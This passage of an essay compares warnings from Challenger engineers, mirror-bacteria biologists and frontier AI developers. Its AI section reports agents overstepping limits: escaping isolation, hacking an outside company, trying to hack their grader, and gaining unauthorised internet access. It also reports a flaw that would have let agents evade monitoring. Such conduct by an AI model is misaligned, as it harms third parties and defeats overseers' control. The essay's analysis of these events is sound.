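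The Rogers Commission's record fits her description well. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. Engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable, but NASA kept it. In 1981 hot gas eroded an O-ring it was never supposed to touch, to a depth of 0.053 inches, and engineers later used that depth as a benchmark for normal erosion. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol reported that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, which it called "not desirable" but "acceptable". That July, after seeing the damaged backup seal, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for every flight, including Challenger's.

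The Rogers Commission put more weight on bad communication and commercial pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer", although Mason testified that NASA's criticism had little effect on him. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, observes that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Vaughan better explains why competent people kept flying with a bad joint for years, but the Commission better explains the final evening, when Thiokol's managers withdrew their advice within hours of giving it, without any new test result, after their customer objected.

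### The burden of proof

Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that this requirement was reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues could not prove that the motor would fail, so he withdrew his objection. Boisjoly had the same impression, but others on the call did not. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, thought it was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours.

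Nobody could have met the standard Lund described. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held. So an engineer who claimed to have proved that cold seals always failed would have been wrong, even though the launch killed seven people.

A better standard would compare the harm of waiting with the harm of an accident. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 10,000 times as bad as waiting a day for warmer weather, NASA should wait whenever the cold adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the chance of losing them. Boisjoly could not show that failure was likely, but nobody could have shown that the added risk was below 1 in 10,000 at a temperature more than 20 degrees below that of any previous launch.

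Mulloy had a reasonable complaint. Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and he feared that under a 53°F limit the shuttle might not fly until April. The shuttle would never fly if any engineer's unease could ground it, but Thiokol's engineers had also presented a failure mechanism, a bench test and soot from an earlier flight. NASA could also have postponed this launch without accepting a permanent rule. In the first call that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

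The objection about competence that had hurt the Chicago scientists in 1945 carried little weight against Boisjoly and Thompson, who were among the people who knew most about the seals. Their warning was specific, but it still failed because their managers treated any remaining doubt as a reason to launch. Applegate faced the same difficulty, with money also at stake. The DC-10 stayed in service after Windsor while its maker worked on the door, and Convair had to be ready to pay for any bigger repair it wanted.

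### What happened to the engineers

Applegate and Boisjoly kept their warnings inside their companies, and neither resigned in protest, unlike some employees of AI companies in later years. Boisjoly testified that once he had been heard, he would never have taken away management's right to decide. The two men seem to have suffered little for their warnings, though Boisjoly did suffer for telling the truth afterwards.

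McDonald told the Rogers Commission about the teleconference, and Boisjoly gave it his July memorandum. According to GlobalSpec, people were both praising and condemning them within days of the accident. Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) recounts that Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him and that he was forced out of the company. His colleagues raised the loyalty objection even though they had seen his warning come true. Thiokol also took McDonald off his job, but after protests from the Commission and members of Congress, it put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Ebeling retired soon after the accident and blamed himself for it until shortly before he died in 2016. Historians have written little about Applegate's later career.

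In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Boisjoly its Award for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility, and he spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics. This recognition came from outside Thiokol, and an engineer there deciding whether to speak up would have learned more from how Boisjoly's colleagues had treated him.

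## Biologists who stopped work towards mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which do not exist and which some of them had hoped to create. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria "should not be created". The paper appeared in the journal *Science* and came with a 299-page technical report.

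### Mirror molecules and mirror cells

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed units. Molecules in a cell work by fitting together, and a mirror-image molecule often doesn't fit. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but their bodies can't use it for energy.

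Chemists have made mirror molecules for decades. Some are useful as medicines because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down and the immune system mostly doesn't react to them. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Laboratories have also made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material, but none of these mirror molecules can reproduce by itself.

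A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell made of mirror-image molecules, able to grow and divide. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. The most obvious way to make one would be to learn to build an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts, then repeat the process with mirror parts. Nobody has managed the first stage. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota came closer with SpudCell, an assembly of ordinary chemical components that copied its own genome, grew and divided for a few generations.

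### Why natural defences might fail

A mirror bacterium would have trouble finding food, since many nutrients are chiral. But some, such as glycerol, are not, and Adamala and colleagues thought many natural environments, and the insides of animals, contained enough of these for common bacteria to grow.

Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and in a healthy animal the immune system clears them. The immune system relies heavily on recognising molecules by their shape. To make antibodies against a protein, for instance, it usually has to cut the protein into pieces and display them to other cells. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist being cut and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked. Because they would not need to adapt to each host, they might do this in a very wide range of animals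 and plants.

Outside the body, viruses called phages kill many bacteria, but phages need a bacterium's machinery to reproduce and couldn't use machinery of the opposite handedness. Many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest mirror ones, and most natural antibiotics might not harm them. If so, mirror bacteria could persist in soil and water and repeatedly expose people, animals and crops to infection. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

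Some parts of this argument are much better supported than others. Mirror bacteria's resistance to phages follows almost directly from how phages reproduce. The prediction that the immune system would fail against them is an extrapolation from experiments on single proteins to a whole living cell, and the prediction that they would spread globally depends on several such inferences.

### The authors' change of mind

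"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" was written by a group that included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and Craig Venter, who had led the private effort to sequence the human genome. The group's synthetic biologists worked with specialists in immunology, plant disease and microbial ecology. The scientists who drafted rules for plasmids at Asilomar in 1975 had lacked help from such specialists.

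In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute describe how they came to sign. They recall that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018, hoping to study a simple form of life with little contamination from ordinary cells and to make drugs that the body would not break down. They expected mirror cells not to interact with most normal molecules and cells.

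Other enthusiasts had thought mirror life would be safe because it couldn't interact with ordinary life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church, who later signed the warning, and Ed Regis had proposed in *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a self-contained system that would not affect other life. But the same lack of interaction would make it hard for ordinary life to kill. The warning's signatories reached this conclusion by working through existing evidence, and most had at first been sceptical that mirror bacteria could pose major risks.

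The biologists gave up a long-term goal, which was a smaller sacrifice than Paul Berg made when he postponed his tumour-virus experiment. Nobody seems to have lost a job or a large grant. The warning also served their field, since Adamala and Glass argued that synthetic biologists need to keep the public's trust. Even so, it is hard to see a selfish motive for telling funders not to pay for something they had hoped to build.

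The consistency objection applies only partly to Adamala and Glass. They stopped working towards mirror cells but still support research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness, which participants in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) called a prerequisite for mirror life. The distinction is reasonable, because ordinary synthetic cells are useful in themselves and lack the properties feared in mirror cells. But the research will keep lowering one of the main technical barriers to making a mirror bacterium.

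### What they requested

Adamala and colleagues asked governments and institutions not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders to announce that they would not support it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a full mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They suggested considering a system to monitor purchases of the chemical units of mirror DNA and RNA. They sought no new limits on other work with mirror molecules, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue.

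The scientists asked for a moratorium that would lapse if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. It was stricter than the recombinant DNA rules of 1976, which had let researchers do many risky experiments in weakened bacteria. The scientists rejected that approach for mirror bacteria because weakened strains might evolve, or escape through human error, and because someone could fairly easily remove the safeguards from a harmless version once it existed.

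### The response in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, held a roundtable on the subject. Winter and Yizhi Cai, who co-wrote the paper, took part. The group favoured an international agreement to monitor research into self-replicating mirror cells, but opposed stopping all research called "mirror life", since the term sometimes includes useful molecules.

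Participants at the Asilomar anniversary conference that February signed an appeal against mirror life. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June, and The Debrief reported a consensus that self-regulation would not be enough. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists further meetings at the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. It also reports that several American funders had confirmed they would not pay for research aimed at mirror life, while UKRI, Britain's main public funder, had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

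International bodies also issued warnings in 2026. In February, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* warned that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offered few foreseeable benefits. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* rated the risks from mirror molecules as low but those from self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", and proposed a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium.

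These statements show that the warning was persuasive, but they add little evidence that it is correct, because the WHO, for example, relied heavily on the *Science* paper. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), two microbiologists who did not co-write that paper, provide a better check. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, they applied a framework they had developed earlier for experiments on infectious agents. They concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing, but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

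In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classes this work as dangerous gain-of-function research, a category for work that makes a biological agent more harmful. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must also report any such work they do with other funds. The policy does not bind companies that take no federal money, and according to one of its footnotes, stopping all such research would require legislation. There is also no binding global ban.

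### The unsettled line

Almost everyone in this debate accepts research on small mirror molecules and opposes making a mirror cell. They disagree about the research in between, particularly on the mirror ribosome. A ribosome assembles a cell's proteins. A mirror version could make large mirror proteins for research and medicine, but a mirror bacterium would need one too. According to the WHO, some scientists regard building a mirror ribosome as a red line. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to build one.

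Participants in the British roundtable suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA, which would allow short strands for drugs but prevent a complete genome. The limit would also hamper attempts to store data in long strands. *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2025) describes a proposal by John Evans and four colleagues to replace a ban with a series of decision points, at which researchers would weigh the dangers before continuing. The *Straits Times* article, whose author's university co-hosted a meeting on mirror life in Singapore in September 2026, similarly recommends closer scrutiny as research begins to combine the necessary capabilities. It reports that scientists have not agreed on where to set the limits.

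### Objections

The authors admit that the harm is conjectural. One of them, Michael Kay, said there was not enough information for "a definitive estimate", according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. The British roundtable pointed out that the mismatch in handedness might also make the bacteria less harmful, for example by preventing some kinds from invading host cells. Nobody knows how much this would offset their ability to evade the immune system. Some existing antibiotics would probably work against them, but no one could treat a whole ecosystem.

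In the 1970s, scientists could test part of the fear about recombinant DNA on mice. An equivalent test for mirror bacteria would require making them. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as the biologists who stopped this work recommend, but such experiments might never provide compelling evidence of safety, and the moratorium could become permanent. That would be a serious loss for a technology with large benefits, but it seems justified for mirror bacteria because even critics of the moratorium have identified few benefits that only a living mirror cell could provide.

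Critics also argue that the technology is too distant to need restrictions. The scientists who issued the warning thought it was at least a decade away, while the British roundtable reported some consensus on "at least decades". *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years. Chemistry World's *Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international experts* reported that Zhu supported a cautious approach when the warning came out, but doubted that anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that he and others have since called a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature.

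Because mirror bacteria are still a long way off, there is good reason not to restrict today's work on mirror molecules very much. But the goal of creating the bacteria is easiest to renounce now, before anyone has invested in it. They could also arrive sooner than estimated. The Straits Times cites Dario Amodei's argument that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed.

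Richard Ebright, a chemist and biosafety expert at Rutgers University, called a ban "completely non-controversial", according to GMWatch, a campaign group. But he said the technology had no prospect of succeeding in this decade, and he and other critics thought the publicity distracted from risky virus research already under way. That concern was fair in 2024, but the American government later dealt with both issues in the same policy.

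Scientists who work on mirror molecules worry that rules against mirror life will hinder them. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, said that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. He and Zhu have a professional stake in avoiding restrictions, but participants in the British roundtable shared their concern. They noted that chemists can't yet make some promising mirror molecules at scale, and that a mirror organism might be able to. The WHO replies that advances in chemical synthesis could meet the need. If they don't, giving up mirror bacteria will deprive some patients of useful drugs, unless a mirror ribosome working outside a cell can supply them. That possibility is a reason to be careful about banning mirror ribosomes.

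By explaining why mirror bacteria would be so dangerous, the public warning may also have drawn attention to them as a weapon. But the idea was already in print, and scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades. Without the warning, other researchers would have kept working towards mirror cells in the belief that they were harmless, as Adamala and Glass had. The difficulty and expense of making mirror bacteria also protect against misuse for now, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that continued progress could lower the cost and allow more people to try.

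### Why stopping was easier

Few people had to stop work. Adamala and Glass wrote that "very few laboratories" were interested in creating mirror life, and several of the scientists who were interested signed the warning. Writers in Think Global Health reported that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had halted, and that they knew of no scientist who still had that long-term goal. Some interest remains, though. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium of the Biophysical Society of Japan where one speaker presented estimates of the economic benefits and argued that synthesising mirror life would greatly speed up the development of new drugs and materials. Other speakers covered the risks.

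Little money was also at stake. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay from December 2024, calls the work a minor subfield without heavy funding. Researchers have estimated that creating mirror microbes would cost about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Funders could therefore prevent their creation by declining to pay for it, whereas NASA would have had to ground a working shuttle to act fully on Boisjoly's warning. No company had a mirror bacterium to sell. The mirror drugs already in use are made by chemical synthesis, and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked for no new restrictions on those drugs.

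No government is known to be racing to build mirror bacteria. The 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China and the United States, so they were not asking one country to hold back while a rival went ahead. They could have missed a secret programme, as most of the scientists at Asilomar missed the Soviet biological weapons programme. But a government that released mirror bacteria would have no reliable way to keep them from its own people and crops.

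## Warnings from the developers of frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Researchers and executives at the companies that train frontier AI have warned about it while building more powerful versions. These companies already earn billions of dollars from the technology, whereas the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria had no product to protect.

### The first warnings

On 30 May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had announced at the start of the month that he had left Google, also signed. The signers did not describe how AI might cause extinction or ask for any specific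 action, so any government could agree with them without changing its policies.

Two months earlier, another open letter had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world and researchers could have learned little about the danger by studying them. His point about research is fair, but legislators could have used the time. In the same essay, he regretted that laws can take time to pass while AI advances very quickly (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

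In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter about the companies. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. OpenAI had recently dissolved one of its best-known safety teams. The employees argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to support open criticism. They also asked for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. These requests were much more specific than anything in the 2023 statement, and a company could have granted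 them all without slowing its work.

Amodei's warnings became more urgent in early 2026. In January he published a 38-page essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it as warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people acted quickly. In February he told the *New York Times* that "something will go wrong with someone's AI system. Hopefully not ours" (quoted in Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

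### The Hugging Face attack

That July, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Between the 11th and 13th, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

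Amodei wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Some newspapers described the episode as a joint project or an experiment by the two companies, which made it sound as if Hugging Face had agreed to it.

The attack is good evidence for one part of the earlier warnings. AI researchers had said for years that a system trained to succeed at a task might pursue success in ways its makers never intended, and that the makers might not notice in time. In this case both happened. A sceptic can blame ordinary bad security, because OpenAI had told the agents to practise hacking and then failed to isolate them. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July gives this some support, since its models had breached three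 outside organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. But the researchers never claimed that developers would be careful. If two of the leading companies cannot reliably contain their current models, that is a reason to worry about stronger ones.

The attack is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Amodei tried to connect the two by forecasting that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is more specific than anything in the 2023 statement, but a year without such an attack would not refute it, because it is only about what such a swarm could do.

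### "Pacing the Frontier"

About two weeks after the attack, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

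The signers wanted governments to have a way to slow or halt AI development later, presumably including ways for each country to check that the others were complying. They did not ask for a halt or a slowdown at the time, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Many people missed this, including Hadas Gold of CNN, who reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development.

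By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to an unofficial copy of the list posted on GitHub (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*). The programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signers included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's company, was conspicuously missing.

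Just under half the early signatures came from Anthropic. By a count that evening, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These figures don't measure how many AI researchers disagreed, because staff had only one day to sign and the staff totals, taken from LinkedIn, would have included salespeople and lawyers. They do show that support was highest at Anthropic, which was founded to take such warnings seriously.

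OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The thirteen employees behind the 2024 letter had criticised their employers, and almost half of them hid their names. In 2026 most signers were agreeing in public with their own chief executives, so staff at OpenAI and Anthropic risked little by signing, and nobody there could easily accuse them of disloyalty. The letter shows that the fear is common among senior people, but an employee's signature is weaker evidence of sincerity when the employer supports the letter.

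The signers also disagreed with one another. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the companies were in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down. Another colleague, Micah Carroll, thought governments might soon want an indefinite ban.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter had achieved this breadth by being vague. Readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out and hack companies, while some signers meant the end of humanity. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, people would close it, and the engineers would not begin their joint statement by praising what it could do for commuters. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity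 was deliberate and worth the extra signatures. He is probably right that a blunter letter would have had far fewer, but the ambiguity also means that the 1,324 names can't be read as a count of people who expect a catastrophe.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who chose sensible-sounding words for the press expressed fear in private.

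He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to build advanced AI first. He suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. He feared a later system that would improve itself faster than anyone could supervise it.

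Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Scripps News misreported this estimate as "under 10%". Hubinger said that current models were not an extinction threat. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post in which Hubinger cited Anthropic's official assessment that present AI has little chance of gaining such power.

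Coxon was a good witness to what his colleagues at Anthropic believed, which Hubinger confirmed, but a weaker one to the company's conduct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had worked there for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. His complaint was that a company under pressure to win a race would eventually have to cut corners, an argument anyone can examine without relying on what he saw.

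Anthropic employees own none of their shares until they have worked there for six months, so Coxon gave up all of his by leaving after four. He could have kept some by waiting two more months to leave and post the same words. His decision not to wait is about as strong as any evidence a warner could offer against the charge that he was trying to raise the company's value.

His posts reached an enormous audience, more than 125 million views by Mint's count, but views measure attention and not belief.

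### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He said he had changed his mind about speed because of the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thought this process had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

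Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety promises and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

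The order makes sense, because an agreement to slow down is worth little if nobody outside the companies that sign it can see what they are doing. But the step Anthropic took on its own did not slow AI development.

Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thereby withdrew most of his agreement. Holding back public releases also would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which came from a model that OpenAI was using internally. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, ETV Bharat reported, and gave the example of Meta delaying one of its own Muse models over safety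 and security concerns. His approach would let each company decide for itself when to wait, an arrangement that the July signers thought would break down under competition.

### What the companies did

In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the rewritten safety policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the reasoning in "Pacing the Frontier" that slowing down alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage. It also means that Anthropic weakened the pledge while the danger it was meant to address was getting closer.

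Both companies nevertheless stopped some work during the summer and autumn. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

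During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own systems. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, disclosed a weakness they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

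These pauses are some evidence that the companies meant what they said, because idle training time is expensive. But a company that cared only about lawsuits would also stop work after its product had broken into someone else's computers. The pauses are more useful as evidence about competition. They show that a leading company can stop for a week or two without its rivals' agreement, though not whether it could stop for a year.

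AI companies kept releasing models and raising money throughout this period. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) notes that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing increasingly powerful models. Anthropic had also confidentially filed a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, and xAI had raised $20 billion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* mentions both alongside the warnings.

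### The speed limit of November

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law to govern the companies at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
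- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable new model could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no figures for these levels.

The waiting period matters most if AI takes over AI research. If each model did all the work of building the next one almost instantly, a 90-day wait between generations would still limit them to about four a year. If building a model takes four months, the same wait lengthens each cycle from about 120 days to 210. The rule therefore slows a runaway process more than ordinary progress, which is presumably why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor. Its weakness is that regulators would have to decide which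 models count as much more capable, and know what a company was doing with them in private.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. On the same assumptions, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. It said no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

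This comes closer to a costly warning than anything else an AI company has done, because Anthropic accepted a delay that no accident or regulator had forced on it. The cost is hard to estimate. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, and it described the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. It can drop them whenever a rival pulls ahead, which makes them weaker than the pledge it removed in February.

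Punto Informatico reports that six METR evaluators have had access to new Claude models since mid-October. In a second post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because the companies had trade secrets to protect.

Amodei also answered the consistency objection. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology, and that a careful company at the front can lead others to adopt better practices. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are so great. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

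Amodei's consistency depends on that last promise, and Mowshowitz pointed out that Amodei did not explain how Anthropic would find out. The omission is important because the company's head of alignment science says that the company has no plan for superintelligence. Amodei and Hubinger may both be right, if careful work can make the risk small and nobody has yet done enough of it. But readers would then need to know what result would persuade Anthropic that time had run out.

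### How people judged the warnings

Some people believed the warnings because of who gave them. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, said that "Pacing the Frontier" read almost like "a call for help" from people who were releasing products faster than they knew how to control them. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a post about Amodei's January essay, the blogger saanyaojha rejected the familiar charge that Amodei was protecting his market position, and thought he felt obliged to describe what he saw coming. Both had little evidence beyond the warners' position and tone, which critics doubt when they suspect the warners of self-interest.

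Quartz wrote that the same January essay also read as a positioning statement. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf made this case most carefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he observed that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares by describing a $30 trillion market. A company in front has less to lose from a rule that slows everyone. Karpf concluded that the industry should not be left to police itself, which did not depend on Amodei being insincere. By November, Amodei was himself asking for binding law.

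The content of the November proposal is better evidence about self-interest than the timing. A company that wanted regulation to protect itself would usually ask for a national law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei asked for a national law that left states free to go further, left companies liable for harm, and exempted smaller firms. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that only the incumbents could afford the lawyers, so they would end up writing the rules. His objection has some merit for a company trying to reach the frontier, but none for the thousands that only build on other companies' models.

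Other parts of Amodei's programme do suit Anthropic. He wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China and action against unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Both would hold back Anthropic's competitors, whether or not they improved safety. If the warnings were meant to slow rivals, they were not slowing Google, which released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

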